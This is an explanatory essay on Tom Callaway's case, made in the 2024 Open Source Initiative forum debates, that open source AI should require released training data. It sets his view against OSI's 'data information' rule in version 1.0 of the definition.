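# Tom Callaway's argument that open source AI requires open training data

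## Open source, the four freedoms and what the AI definition requires

Tom "spot" Callaway is a principal open source strategist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to FOSS Backstage's *Tom "spot" Callaway* (2024), he previously spent almost twenty years at the Linux company Red Hat and helped write the packaging and legal guidelines of Fedora, a free operating system. The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. Callaway argues that the definition fails because it requires developers to publish information about their training data but not the data itself.

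The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD), the criteria for open source software licences. Callaway complains that OSI insists on a condition for software that it dropped for AI.

### Why source code matters

Programmers write software as source code, and a compiler translates it into the binary file a computer runs. Someone who has only the binary can run and copy the program but will find it hard to see how it works or change it.

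The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program must give its users: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. OSI shortens these to use, study, modify and share. The Foundation calls access to the source code "a precondition" for studying and changing a program, and for distributing modified versions.

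The Free Software Foundation defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in". The source is therefore whatever form the developer works on, and deliberately scrambled code does not qualify.

Clause 2 of the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition* (2006) uses almost the same test. A program must come with its source code or a well-publicised way to get it for "no more than a reasonable reproduction cost". The source must be in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program, so intermediate forms such as a translator's output do not count. The Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that source code is required because "you can't evolve programs without modifying them".

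### From training data to weights

A machine-learning model has no single text that serves as its source code. To make a language model, developers first collect training data, usually a very large body of text. They run code that filters it, removes duplicates and cuts it into tokens, the short fragments that the model processes. A training program then starts with weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, set more or less at random. It feeds the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the developers have a finished file of weights. Anyone who wants to run the model needs that file, the architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and the code that applies them to an input, but not the training data.

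In May 2024 the AWS open source team proposed making training data mandatory for open source AI. Julia Ferraioli presented the proposal in a forum post, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, which argued that "data is the equivalent of source code". On that view, the training code is like a compiler and the weights are like a binary.

The comparison between model weights and binaries is imperfect. People often change weights directly, which programmers avoid doing with binaries. A programmer can also often rebuild the same binary from the same source, but Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director during the drafting, pointed out in the thread that retraining does not produce an identical system. He had already urged participants to stop looking for "the source of AI" and to ask instead which components a person needs "to change the output given an input".

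OSI held that the preferred form for modifying an AI system is a bundle of components. One participant in the forum thread that announced draft 0.0.8 found this baffling, arguing that source and binary are two forms of one program, but a dataset is not another form of the model. Maffulli replied that modifying a trained system takes many things, and "those many things are the form".

The Foundation's practical test does not settle the matter, because developers work on the weights when they adapt a finished model but go back to the data and the training code when they make its successor.

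Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new data, starting from its existing weights, so it doesn't require access to the original data. Retraining starts from the beginning, using the original data or an altered version of it. Danish Contractor, another participant in the AWS team's thread, illustrated the difference with the example of someone who wants a version of a model that never learned from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning can add newer facts, but it gives no assurance that the old ones are gone. The person would have to remove Wikipedia from the dataset and retrain the model on the rest.

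Retraining also matters for study. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes researchers who inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and watched how the model memorised and forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had released the full dataset and intermediate checkpoints. Steen-James concludes that weights alone limit the freedom to modify and do not allow full study, so OSI and Callaway's side agree on open weights.

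They disagreed about what "modify" means. The AWS team's post defined modification as "changing the system before a model is trained", which excludes fine-tuning, while Maffulli's test of changing the output includes it. An objection to Maffulli's looser test, raised in the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, is based on the Free Software Foundation's rule that a program is not free if its users may make only the changes that someone else considers improvements. That rule concerns a user's rights under a licence, so it applies to missing data only by analogy. The analogy still has some force, because the Foundation requires source code on the grounds that permission to modify a program is worth little without the means to do so.

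The Open Source Initiative (OSI) did not say that fine-tuning was enough, however. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written about draft 0.0.8, said the aim was to give people "all the tools and instructions to recreate that AI system from scratch". Maffulli expected that people would retrain to build better systems or fix faults, though not merely to check a build. Both sides therefore wanted retraining to be possible, but they disagree about whether a description of the data makes it possible.

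### How OSI drafted the definition

OSI began with podcasts and panels on AI in 2022 and held its first meeting on a definition in San Francisco in June 2023. FOSSlife's *OSI Seeks to Define Open Source AI* quotes OSI's recap of the early discussions, in which participants "generally agreed" that the OSD did not cover the new systems. The gap was in clause 2, which concerns the preferred form for modifying a program. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody could then say clearly what that form was for an AI system.

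Lawmakers also added pressure. The European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open source AI, but legislators struggled to say which systems qualified, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Meanwhile, companies were calling models open source but restricting who could use them and for what.

OSI used a process it calls co-design, with workshops, fortnightly online meetings and a public forum. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part. Early in 2024, four working groups each examined one system. FLOSShub's *FLOSS Research*, which reposts OSI's weekly updates, lists these as the language models Llama 2, Pythia and BLOOM, and the computer vision library OpenCV. The groups voted on which components a user must have in order to exercise the four freedoms, working from a list in the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme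 for grading AI releases.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) then totalled the votes for each component and compared each total with the mean. A component with more than twice the mean was "required", and one with between 1.5 times and twice the mean was "likely required". A component with between half the mean and the mean was "likely not required", and one with less than half was "not required". This method ranked components against one another but did not test whether a person could retrain a model without a given component, which is the question Callaway's side cares about. Training datasets ranked below training code and information about the data. OSI cites that result, along with the legal obstacles to sharing data, as a reason for its choice.

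The board also wanted the definition by October 2024. It had to be "rooted in current practice", come with examples of systems that passed, and have support from those who deploy AI, its end users and people affected by its decisions. A rule that almost no existing system met would have been hard to reconcile with those requirements.

Draft 0.0.5 appeared in February 2024. Draft 0.0.8, the first one Callaway's team criticized, was open for comment in May. Draft 0.0.9 followed in August, and a release candidate came out in the autumn. OSI announced version 1.0 at a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina.

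### What version 1.0 requires

Under version 1.0, the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system has three elements: the weights and other parameters; the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data; and "data information". The developer must release the code under OSI-approved licences and the other two elements under OSI-approved terms.

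The term "OSI-approved" is contentious. Mitchell notes in *Open Source When We Say So* that a package under a new licence permitting everything would still fall outside the definition until OSI approved the licence.

The OSAID requires AI developers to release their training code because that code is not standardised, whereas the OSD does not require programmers to supply a compiler. A model released only as weights does not meet the definition. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

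The wording on data changed between the drafts and the final text, and much of the criticism concerns the drafts. In draft 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative required "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system", enough for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The checklist in the same draft listed training datasets as optional components whose inclusion was "appreciated". The draft's examples of the required information included "the training data sets used", which might seem to mean the datasets themselves if read without the checklist.

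The word "similar" could be read broadly. For example, OSI said that a model whose developer had licensed data directly from Reddit would qualify if others could build an equivalent with Reddit material from an existing dataset such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The phrase remained in draft 0.0.9, which Willison (2024) quotes in *Debate over “open source AI” term brings new push to formalize definition*.

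Version 1.0 omits it. The information must now be enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", and OSI replaced the examples with three things that the developer must provide:

1. a complete description of all the training data, including any that is unshareable, covering its provenance, scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled, processed and filtered;
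2. a list of all publicly available training data and where to obtain it;
3. a list of any training data that third parties can supply, saying where others can get it, "including for fee".

Under version 1.0, the Reddit licensee would have to name the Reddit data and say where others can buy it. Complaints that a developer could just point to "similar" data therefore apply to the drafts and mostly don't apply to version 1.0. The complaint that developers don't have to hand over the data applies to version 1.0 as much as to draft 0.0.8. The two wordings were easy to confuse even on release day, when the announcement by the Open Source Initiative (2024) included a supportive statement from Mozilla that still quoted the "same or similar data" phrase.

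### What a developer can withhold

| Training data | What the developer must publish | What the developer may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Public, such as web pages | A description, a list and where to obtain it | The copy used in training |
| Obtainable from a third party, such as a licensed archive | A description, a list and where to obtain it | The data, which others may have to buy |
| Unshareable, such as patient records | A description | The data |

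Even public data can become hard to obtain, because web pages change and disappear. OSI concedes in its answers that such data can degrade as links break. Ferraioli had asked on the forum for the dates when developers retrieved their pages, but version 1.0 does not mention such dates or preserved copies.

Version 1.0 of the AI definition departs most clearly from the software rules in its treatment of data for sale. The OSD caps the price of source code at the cost of reproducing it, but version 1.0 does not cap what a third party may charge for data. The Free Software Foundation treats making users pay to exercise a freedom as equivalent to not granting it.

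A company that trains a diagnostic model on hospital scans it can't share could comply with the definition by publishing the weights, the code and a thorough description of the data. OSI says the description should let another hospital assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. That hospital could then retrain the model. A programmer without patient scans could fine-tune the model, but would have to find scans elsewhere to retrain it.

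It is unclear whether this meets the requirement of a "substantially equivalent system". The old phrase at least indicated that the skilled person would have the same or similar data. Version 1.0 does not specify whether that person has any comparable data. Without such data, no description of the scans would be detailed enough, and the model would fail the requirement.

A harder case is a developer who could lawfully release a dataset but prefers to keep it from competitors. According to OSI's answers, open training data "must be shared", and Maffulli's 2025 talk, *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, lists the full dataset as a requirement "unless legally impossible". Steen-James's account from September 2026 is looser, with developers releasing "either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was built". The definition was still at version 1.0 in November 2026, as Open Source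 Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) shows. It does not require developers to share any data and has no test for what makes data unshareable, so its wording allows the developer to keep the dataset and publish the description.

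## May 2024: the proposal to make training data a requirement

When OSI announced draft 0.0.8 on its forum, it called the draft "feature complete" and predicted debate over word choices rather than structure. The AWS open source team then asked to change the structure. *Overarching concerns with Draft v.0.0.8 and suggested modifications* (Ferraioli and Callaway, 2024), posted on the forum in the week before 20 May 2024, set out their objections and supplied replacement text. Maffulli asked Ferraioli to repost the material on data in a separate thread, where much of the argument about it took place.

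### The case for requiring data

The reasoning in the joint post has five steps:

1. A definition of open source AI should ensure that people can modify AI systems.
2. Modifying a system means changing it before anyone trains the model, which goes deeper than fine-tuning.
3. People need the training data to make changes at that stage.
4. Draft 0.0.8 lists the training datasets as optional.
5. A developer can therefore satisfy the draft and still leave users unable to modify the system.

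The post defines modification only in a bracketed note, and more narrowly than the Open Source Initiative's draft, which said users must be free to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output". Ferraioli and Callaway didn't need the narrower definition, because "any purpose" also covers changes that require retraining, such as Contractor's removal of Wikipedia. But they did need to show that retraining requires the original data and that a good description of it would not be enough.

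They cited the grading scheme behind OSI's own checklist for support. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) argues that full transparency and reproducibility require developers to release all their datasets. However, it also says that its lowest grade, an openly licensed model with documentation but no datasets, contains everything a person needs to "study, modify, redistribute and build upon" the model. The framework therefore supports the claim that reproducing a model requires its data, but gives little support to the claim that modifying it does.

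Ferraioli asked whether anyone could recreate the model without the data. People usually told her that they could acquire their own, which she thought "undercuts the promise of open source". In the second thread, she credited Callaway with the example of a developer who describes a Reddit dataset in full. Even with that description, the model isn't really open source if everyone else has to pay for a licence before they can modify it. The example also counts against version 1.0, which doesn't cap what third parties may charge.

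### The proposed text

Ferraioli and Callaway wanted to replace the "data information" entry with one called "Data", covering "the data used to train and/or run the system", including anything the developer later used to fine-tune or retrain the model. All of this data would need an open licence. They also wanted to move the testing, validation and benchmarking datasets from the optional list to the required one, and to delete the rest of the optional list.

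The clause's one exception allowed a developer who could not distribute a dataset "for legal or regulatory reasons" to release a "high quality equivalent synthetic dataset" instead, clearly marked as synthetic. It would not have covered a developer who wanted to keep data from competitors. According to the post, a synthetic dataset was "equivalent" if training the model on it achieved comparable results.

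Ferraioli and Callaway also complained in the post that terms such as "sufficiently", "skilled" and "substantially equivalent" came without guidance. All three are still in version 1.0. They feared, too, that a developer could add an overall licence to the separately licensed components and use it to restrict what people did with the model's outputs, so they proposed banning such restrictions.

Finally, they asked for a certification process to launch with version 1.0, because they were sure that vendors would misuse the label. OSI had only ever reviewed licences. In *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, a thread OSI opened on the subject, one participant who had certified systems for a computing benchmark estimated that each AI system would take weeks of work and that OSI would have to hire staff. Ferraioli thought certification was unavoidable while the criteria stayed so subjective,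 though their own clause would have added another subjective term, "high quality equivalent".

### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a medical model on 1,000,000 documents, and 2,000 of them mistakenly give a drug's dose in milligrams instead of micrograms. Users notice that the model sometimes recommends a thousand times the correct dose. Their options for fixing the problem depend on what the developer released. The first two columns below assume that the developer has also published the weights and the training code.

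| | With the data | With data information | With the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Search for the drug, find the faulty documents and trace their source | Learn which sources the developer used, then look for the fault in whatever is still obtainable | Observe the error in the model's answers |
| Reproduce | Retrain on the same 1,000,000 documents | Retrain on a rebuilt dataset, which may differ | Not possible |
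| Change | Correct or remove the 2,000 documents and retrain, or fine-tune | Retrain on the rebuilt dataset, or fine-tune | Fine-tune on correct doses |

A description would mention the fault only if the developer had noticed it. The faulty documents make up 0.2% of the total, so a developer who read 500 documents at random would have about a 37% chance of seeing none of them (0.998 to the power of 500).

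If the documents came from public web pages that haven't changed, data information is nearly as good as the data, because the user can download the same pages. If the website has since corrected its figures, a model trained on the rebuilt dataset may give the right dose, but the user won't learn why the original gave the wrong one. If the documents were private clinical notes, the user can't download them.

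Fine-tuning may well correct the recommendation at a small fraction of the cost of retraining, but the user still can't tell what else the model learned from those 2,000 documents.

### Whether data is the equivalent of source code

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 20 May names Valentino Giudice as the first critic of the comparison. He thought "equivalent" was a very liberal choice of word. He argued that nobody knows what operations a program performs without its source code, but a model's architecture and software framework show what operations it performs, and the dataset adds nothing to that. He added that two separately written codebases are different programs, whereas two datasets sampled from essentially the same distribution will produce substantially similar models.

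His point about sampling is his best, because it would justify OSI's phrase "same or similar data". It holds for a model's general behaviour. In the invented example, it would also hold for the dosage error if the error was common across the web, since a second dataset would contain it at about the same rate and the user could find it there. It fails if the error came from a single website or one bad download, and those are the faults a user would most need the developer's own copy to find.

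Ferraioli replied that without the data "you don't know what went into training the system" and can't retrain or "recompile" it. She found it useful to compare a trained model to a software binary, but added that Callaway "has issues with that comparison". So the binary analogy is hers, although he signed the statement that data is the equivalent of source code. That statement doesn't depend on the analogy, because a person can need the data to change a model even if training is nothing like compiling.

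In Ferraioli's thread, a language scientist posting as Mark cited *What's In My Big Data?*, an audit of open training datasets. The audit found questions from well-known benchmarks, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, in several of the datasets. A model trained on such a dataset may score well because it was trained on the questions, and an outsider can check for this directly only by searching the data. Giudice's argument about operations doesn't address this case, because knowing a model's architecture doesn't reveal what it was trained on.

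Some of the evidence suggested that people could modify a model without its training data. A data scientist in the thread said studies had shown that developers could make a language model "unlearn" specific material without the original dataset. The data scientist also listed techniques that add knowledge to a finished model, such as giving it relevant documents along with each question. When discussing whether a person needed direct access to the data, the data scientist said, "Ideally, yes, but in practice, it can be avoided."

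Maffulli objected that nobody retrained models like Pythia or OLMo just to replicate them. Ferraioli "vehemently" disagreed that this settled anything. She said people needed to be able to retrain a model whether or not they were doing so yet, and that a retrained model should match the original statistically even if the two were not identical. Mark cited RedPajama, an attempt to replicate Meta's Llama, as a sign of demand. Maffulli answered that its developers were building a similar model under a permissive licence, and weren't checking that Meta had handed over everything. Both descriptions fit the project, which was hampered because Meta hadn't disclosed its data.

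Ferraioli was also more flexible in discussion than the clause she had signed. Asked about Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, she said that OpenAI's published notes on its data, if complete, would "(almost)" qualify it as open source, though she wanted retrieval dates added. Raw data would be better, she said, "but that is a high bar". Her position was close to asking for better data information. Another participant suggested, as a different compromise, requiring only that the data be available free of charge, whatever its licence. This would have dealt with Callaway's Reddit example without making developers secure an open licence for every dataset.

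### The synthetic-data exception

Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist who had already argued for mandatory datasets, called the synthetic-data idea novel and hoped it could bring the data requirement back into the definition. But he warned that the proposal left "equivalent" undefined, which could open loopholes, the same fault the AWS team had found in OSI's draft. He doubted that this could be fixed in a definition covering AI systems in general, but did not consider it a reason to reject the proposal.

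Ferraioli conceded that the exception was "kicking the can down the road a bit". She wanted developers to justify using it, which would let adopters judge the excuse. The proposed clause did not require this justification, although OSI's summary of the second thread includes it in her proposal.

The Open Source Initiative rejected the idea soon afterwards, saying that synthetic data might work in "some corner cases" but was "expensive and untested at scale". Checking that a substitute is equivalent is expensive because somebody has to train a whole model on it and compare the result with the original model.

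Neither side pointed out that the exception does more for the freedom to modify than for the freedom to study, because the post's test compares the trained models and ignores the contents of the datasets. In the dosage example, the developer could release 1,000,000 synthetic documents that produce an equally capable model and contain none of the 2,000 errors. Users could then retrain and change the model, but they could not find out why the original recommends the wrong dose. If the developer had used the faulty model to write the synthetic documents, some of the errors might carry over, but they would be scattered among new texts and harder to trace.

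### Pythia and OLMo

Maffulli wanted to discuss concrete cases, mainly Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. He considered it one of the best-documented models available. EleutherAI had trained it on the Pile, a public dataset, but The Eye, the archive hosting the dataset, stopped distributing it after a takedown request alleging copyright infringement. Maffulli wrote that Pythia had probably met Ferraioli's standard for a few months, and asked what its status was now. OSI later added that the Pile appeared to be legal to share in Japan, and asked whether a model trained on such a dataset would be open source only there.

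Callaway, whose forum name is spotaws, answered in a post that Ferraioli quoted. He wrote that if a project loses necessary source code for whatever reason, that is a serious concern "whether it is an AI system or a XML library". Open source developers do face this problem with ordinary software, so it isn't a special objection to requiring data. The remedy is much more expensive for a model, though, because a developer who loses part of a dataset may have to retrain the model, while a programmer can just rewrite an infringing file. The Pile still circulated on torrents after the takedown, and another participant linked to a ready-processed copy of Pythia's training data.

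Maffulli had also asked whether the draft was working as intended. In the preliminary results, he wrote, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Falcon, Grok, Llama and Mistral failed for lack of data information. Callaway objected that three of the models failed for other reasons, because Falcon 2 and Llama had licences that restricted use and Mistral 7B came without its source code. OSI replied in its later explanation that the models would have failed even with acceptable licences. That may be true, but models that fail for several reasons are weak evidence that the data rule correctly separates open source AI from the rest.

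Callaway then argued that OLMo should also fail, under OSI's rule or his own. *OLMo* (2024), the paper introducing the model, describes the release of its full training dataset, Dolma, along with the code and weights. But Callaway said Ai2 had licensed Dolma under its ImpACT terms, which carried "significant use restrictions", and asked how an open source system could depend on data that people cannot use.

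Callaway's information was out of date, as a participant called nick pointed out. Ai2 had changed the dataset's licence on 15 April, about a month before the argument, according to its *Making a switch* (2024). The new licence, ODC-BY, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the dataset if they credit it. Callaway was right about the old terms, and White and colleagues also say that the ImpACT licences are not open source. Ferraioli accepted the correction. By her criteria, OLMo now qualified as open source but Pythia still did not, "as the data are not licensed".

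That distinction is hard to defend. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) gives the Pile's licence as the MIT License, a permissive software licence, and acknowledges that some of the contents were copyrighted, including nearly all of Books3, a collection of books. So both datasets had an open licence on the collection as a whole. Another participant objected that Dolma, like the Pile, used material in ways the material's licences did not allow, because Dolma included C4, a dataset of web text whose licences nobody had fully checked. OSI also thought that Dolma had the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, except that nobody had yet sued Ai2.

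The AWS clause did not specify whether the open licence had to cover the collection as a whole or every document in it. Pythia would have qualified until the takedown if the licence only had to cover the collection. If it had to cover every document, both Pythia and OLMo would fail, and the AWS team would lose its best example of a language model that met its standard.

### Callaway's remedy

Callaway suspected that the real reason people objected to requiring training data was a shortage of good open datasets. If so, he wrote, people should "invest time and money in that instead of lowering the bar". He feared that a lower bar would have "a chilling effect broader than AI". The joint post had warned that open-washing would dilute the Open Source Definition itself.

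Callaway accepted that a strict rule would exclude most models at first, and he saw that as a reason to build datasets. He didn't say who should pay or how long it would take, and OSI's board wanted a finished definition by October, with examples that met it. OSI agreed that datasets that people could share internationally were worth having, but considered them a separate problem and planned a series of conferences on data governance.

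Researchers have since built some of what Callaway asked for. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents and patents going back to 1782. The paper came out the year after version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition.

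## June to October 2024: Callaway's public case and OSI's answer

Callaway also made his case outside the forum, in a LinkedIn essay titled *Why Open Data is Necessary for Open Source AI*. The free software news site LWN quoted the essay in its October report on the definition. Callaway wrote it before OSI released version 1.0, so it addresses the drafts.

Callaway argues that a language model cannot exist without data, which makes data a "functional and required source component". He accepts that developers may have good reasons to withhold it. The data may be commercially valuable or confidential, a licence may let them train on it but not share it, or they may fear a lawsuit. In his view, none of these reasons entitles them to call the system open source. His main worry, which a reader quoted in LWN's *Comments on "OSI readies controversial Open AI definition"* (2024), is that if the definition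 has "a loophole that makes data optional", then "we devalue the meaning of 'open source' in all other contexts". He would rather have fewer open source AI systems at first.

### From "necessary" to "source"

Developers need data to build a model, but that alone doesn't mean the data is source code. They also need a compiler to produce a binary, and the OSD doesn't require them to supply one.

A hypothetical free weather program is closer to machine learning. It contains 12 coefficients that its author fitted to private weather station records. The coefficients wouldn't exist without those records, yet few people would deny that the program is open source. Anyone can read the formula, see what each coefficient does and change its value.

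A large language model may have billions of weights, and nobody can tell what each one does by reading them. The training data also largely determines how the model behaves, whereas a compiler doesn't determine what a program is for. Callaway may have chosen the word "functional" to mark that difference. But his argument then depends on what users can understand and change, and no longer on what the developer needed to build the model. The OSD likewise requires source code so that users can understand and change a program.

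One LWN reader answered Callaway by name, using game engines as an example. The engine of the shooter Quake III is open source, although its maps, artwork and sounds are proprietary. The reader also pointed out that nobody requires every C program to be open before calling GCC, a C compiler, free software.

The comparison works for the software that runs a model, which can be open source whether or not the data is, but not for the model itself. People can load new maps into the Quake III engine and play a different game, but they can't replace the training data in a set of weights without training again.

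The weights are most like the game data that the engine loads. Level designers compile Quake III's maps from editable files, which correspond to the training data. A company that released the engine and the compiled maps but withheld the editable files would have an open source engine but a weak claim to an open source game.

### The form people prefer to modify

OSI set out its answer in August in *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition*, which calls training data "a benefit, not a requirement". OSI agreed that data helps people study a system and understand its biases. But it said that data is not part of the preferred form for modifying "an existing AI system", because the model has already learned the "insights and correlations" in the data. Maffulli had argued in June that people adapt models by fine-tuning them, and had called thinking in terms of "source redistribution" a "mental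 trap".

The word "existing" matters because the two sides defined modification differently, and each side's definition already implied its answer on training data. If modifying a model means changing one that somebody has already trained, the weights are the obvious place to start. In May, Ferraioli and Callaway had defined modification as a change made before training, which would naturally start with the data.

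Some practitioners supported OSI. A software developer on OSI's forum said retraining a model like Mistral 7B was entirely outside their budget, and that the weights were "the form I need and want". An LWN reader thought people could do almost anything with the weights, and couldn't meaningfully review all the training data anyway. Another said nobody had managed to reproduce the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though its dataset and training process were public.

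A critic of the August draft asked people to imagine that every compiled copy of the database PostgreSQL disappeared. Programmers could rebuild it from the source code, but nobody could rebuild a model's lost weights from the training code alone. The critic also compared fine-tuning to adding a separate package to a program. The critic's argument shows that data matters for rebuilding a model, although the Stable Diffusion example suggests that even someone with the data may not get the same weights back. The argument doesn't show that people who adapt models would rather work on the data.

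LWN readers also discussed unlearning, which the forum had already debated. One thought it required the original data. Another replied that users can keep training the model and penalise whatever they don't like. This reader admitted that doing so is difficult if users don't know what to look for, but thought they would probably have the same problem with the full dataset. That last point is too pessimistic, because users can search a dataset for faulty documents, as in the dosage example.

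Developers of Debian, a Linux distribution, have argued for over twenty years about what counts as the preferred form for modifying a work. On the forum, a long-time Debian contributor tried to resolve the disagreement over training data by saying that a work can have several preferred forms, depending on what a person wants to do. For example, one musician may edit a score while another edits the recorded sound. On this view, training data is a preferred form for modifying a model, and the weights may be another.

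Debian also asks whether the original author has an advantage over everyone else. It has sometimes accepted machine code as the preferred form because the author had lost the source and had nothing better.

OSI's position is weak by that test whenever a developer keeps the data. In its answers on version 1.0, OSI explains that the software rule gives everyone "the same rights and ability to fork as the original developers", where forking means making one's own version. A developer with the dataset can correct a document and retrain the model, which an outsider with only a description of the data can't do. Maffulli's point about a "mental trap" doesn't solve this problem, because people can ask what the developer has that they lack without using the word "source". OSI had also kept the phrase "preferred form", which the Free Software Foundation uses to define source code.

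OSI's own account also shifted. The same answers include "all legally shareable data used in the training process" among the four things that make up the preferred form, whereas in August OSI had left training data out altogether. Version 1.0 itself does not require all such data to be shared. If it did, OSI and Callaway would mainly disagree about systems whose data nobody can lawfully share.

### The copyright objection

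The most detailed legal argument against requiring open training data came from Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who directs developer policy at GitHub. People who publish open source software normally own the code or have permission to share it. Reda's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* explains that AI developers often neither own their training data nor have permission to share it. The EU, Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that let people copy protected works to train AI, but the EU's exceptions do not let them publish the copies.

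Reda gives the example of text on a public website that keeps its old versions. The author has reserved all rights but has not opted out of AI training, so a developer may train on the text but may not republish it. But the developer can publish which version they used, how and when they retrieved it, and how they tokenized it. Another developer can then legally collect the same text and train on it. Reda concludes that a duty to publish the dataset would add little and rule out a great deal of material.

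This is the best case for data information, because other people can get the data. Their access depends on the text staying online and the author continuing to allow its use. EU law lets authors opt out of training, except for scientific research. If the author opts out later, a company that wants to rebuild the dataset may no longer be allowed to copy text that the first developer copied lawfully.

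Reda also doubts that public domain datasets would solve the problem. Works by US government employees are in the public domain in the United States but not elsewhere. The first version of Mickey Mouse is also out of copyright in the United States, but an 1892 treaty still protects it in Germany. Copying only has to be legal in the country where it happens, whereas anything published online has to be legal wherever people can access it. A commenter on the August draft described a similar gap in Japanese law and added that copyright holders have no incentive to make concessions for AI.

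Callaway already allows for much of this. He agrees that the law can stop developers from sharing data, and he would let them release their models under a label other than "open source AI". Reda goes too far in writing that a data requirement would "render Open Source AI models illegal", because developers could still train the models without using that label. OSI also objects that AI trained only on open data would be a "tiny" niche, but Callaway is willing to start with a small one.

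But "at first" implies that the shortage will pass. Money can pay for new datasets, as the Common Pile later showed, but it can't make copyright terms the same in every country. If Reda is right, the definition would permanently exclude some kinds of model. Callaway could accept that too, but it is a bigger sacrifice than a slow start.

His concessions don't cover federated learning either, which the Open Source Initiative had raised as an example in June. In federated learning, a model trains on data that stays on many devices or in separate institutions, so nobody assembles a dataset. A strict data rule would presumably deny such a model the open source label. Yet its developer holds no dataset that users lack, so Debian's question about the author's advantage would not count against the model.

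OSI's argument about incentives also holds. Developers who disclose their data are easier to sue than secretive competitors who may have trained on the same material. Under Callaway's rule, a developer who documents everything but can't share the data gets no more credit than one who documents nothing. He could answer that the first developer deserves a different label, but "open source" is the label companies want and the one that brings benefits under the EU's AI Act.

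One weakness of the legal argument is its assumption that weights are safer to publish than data. A participant on OSI's forum pointed out that compressing a file from the Linux kernel doesn't free it from the kernel's licence, and suggested that the same might apply to weights. Another recalled a paper that found language models memorized perhaps 1–2% of their training data, but couldn't find the link. If courts treated weights as copies of the texts they can reproduce, some developers would be unable to share either their weights or their data.

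### The loophole argument

An example from ordinary software illustrates Callaway's loophole argument. Suppose a company publishes an accounting program without its tax module, which it licensed from a supplier, and instead provides a thorough description of the module and the supplier's address. The program would not meet the OSD, but version 1.0 of the AI definition allows a developer to do much the same with training data.

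The company couldn't rely on the AI definition, because it does not amend the OSD. Callaway's fear must be that people will get used to a weaker meaning of open source and start to accept it elsewhere. That could happen, but he had little evidence for this prediction in 2024.

In its June explanation, the Open Source Initiative cited precedent against requiring open training data. The GNU project, which develops a free operating system, has long let distributors leave out the source code for system libraries, the standard components that come with an operating system. The term "free software" has survived that exception. But anyone who runs the operating system already has those libraries. A private dataset is more like the missing tax module, because its owner can make changes that nobody else can.

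### What the longer data clause changed

In May, Ferraioli and Callaway had complained that the draft was vague and that users might never get the data. The second complaint mattered more to Callaway. In its 10 June update, the Open Source Initiative conflated the two, reporting that he considered data information insufficient "if the data itself is too vague". In Ferraioli's thread, he had asked how "data you will never have access to" could be a dependency of an open source system.

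Version 1.0 is less vague than the drafts. The Open Source Initiative now requires a "complete description of all data used for training", so a developer who leaves out a source clearly breaks the rule. Under draft 0.0.8, that developer could have argued that the description was detailed enough.

It is still hard to tell whether a description is good enough to build an equivalent system. In its answers, OSI defines a skilled person as someone with the knowledge, experience and competence "to perform a certain duty", which does little to resolve this. In June a forum participant had asked whether anyone could assess data information "short of actually trying to recreate the AI system". OSI has since said that it will not review individual AI systems, so someone else would have to try to recreate them.

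How fully the clause addresses Callaway's complaint about access depends on the training data. If a developer trained a model entirely on public web pages, Callaway's complaint applies only to pages that have since changed or disappeared.

The clause confirms Callaway's fear about data that others must buy. A commenter in the thread *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments* agreed that people have always been free to charge for open source code, but said that anyone who receives the code may share it, which keeps the price at or near zero. They contrasted this with the archive of the *New York Times*.

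Suppose a dataset costs $1 million and 100 groups want to retrain a model on it. They could split the fee and pay $10,000 each if the first buyer were allowed to share copies, but each would have to pay the full $1 million if the seller forbade copying.

In its answers, the Open Source Initiative compares such data to "a purchasable component in an open hardware system". The comparison is weak because a manufacturer has to make another component for each buyer, whereas copying a dataset costs almost nothing. Buyers pay for the data because the owner can refuse them access.

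Version 1.0 states explicitly that users receive only a description of unshareable data. OSI therefore answered part of the complaint about vagueness but kept the rule Callaway objected to most.

### The October post

Callaway wrote in a short LinkedIn post that the definition "damages every established understanding of what 'open source' is" in the hope of attaching the brand to "a 'bigger tent' of things". He added that he was "deeply disappointed".

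The LinkedIn post predates version 1.0 of the definition, although Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, quoted it on 5 December among the criticisms that followed the release. LinkedIn's post numbers encode the time of posting, and the number for this post corresponds to 23 October 2024, five days before the release. The post's web address also contains the words "as all things open approaches", and All Things Open was the conference in Raleigh where OSI was about to announce the definition.

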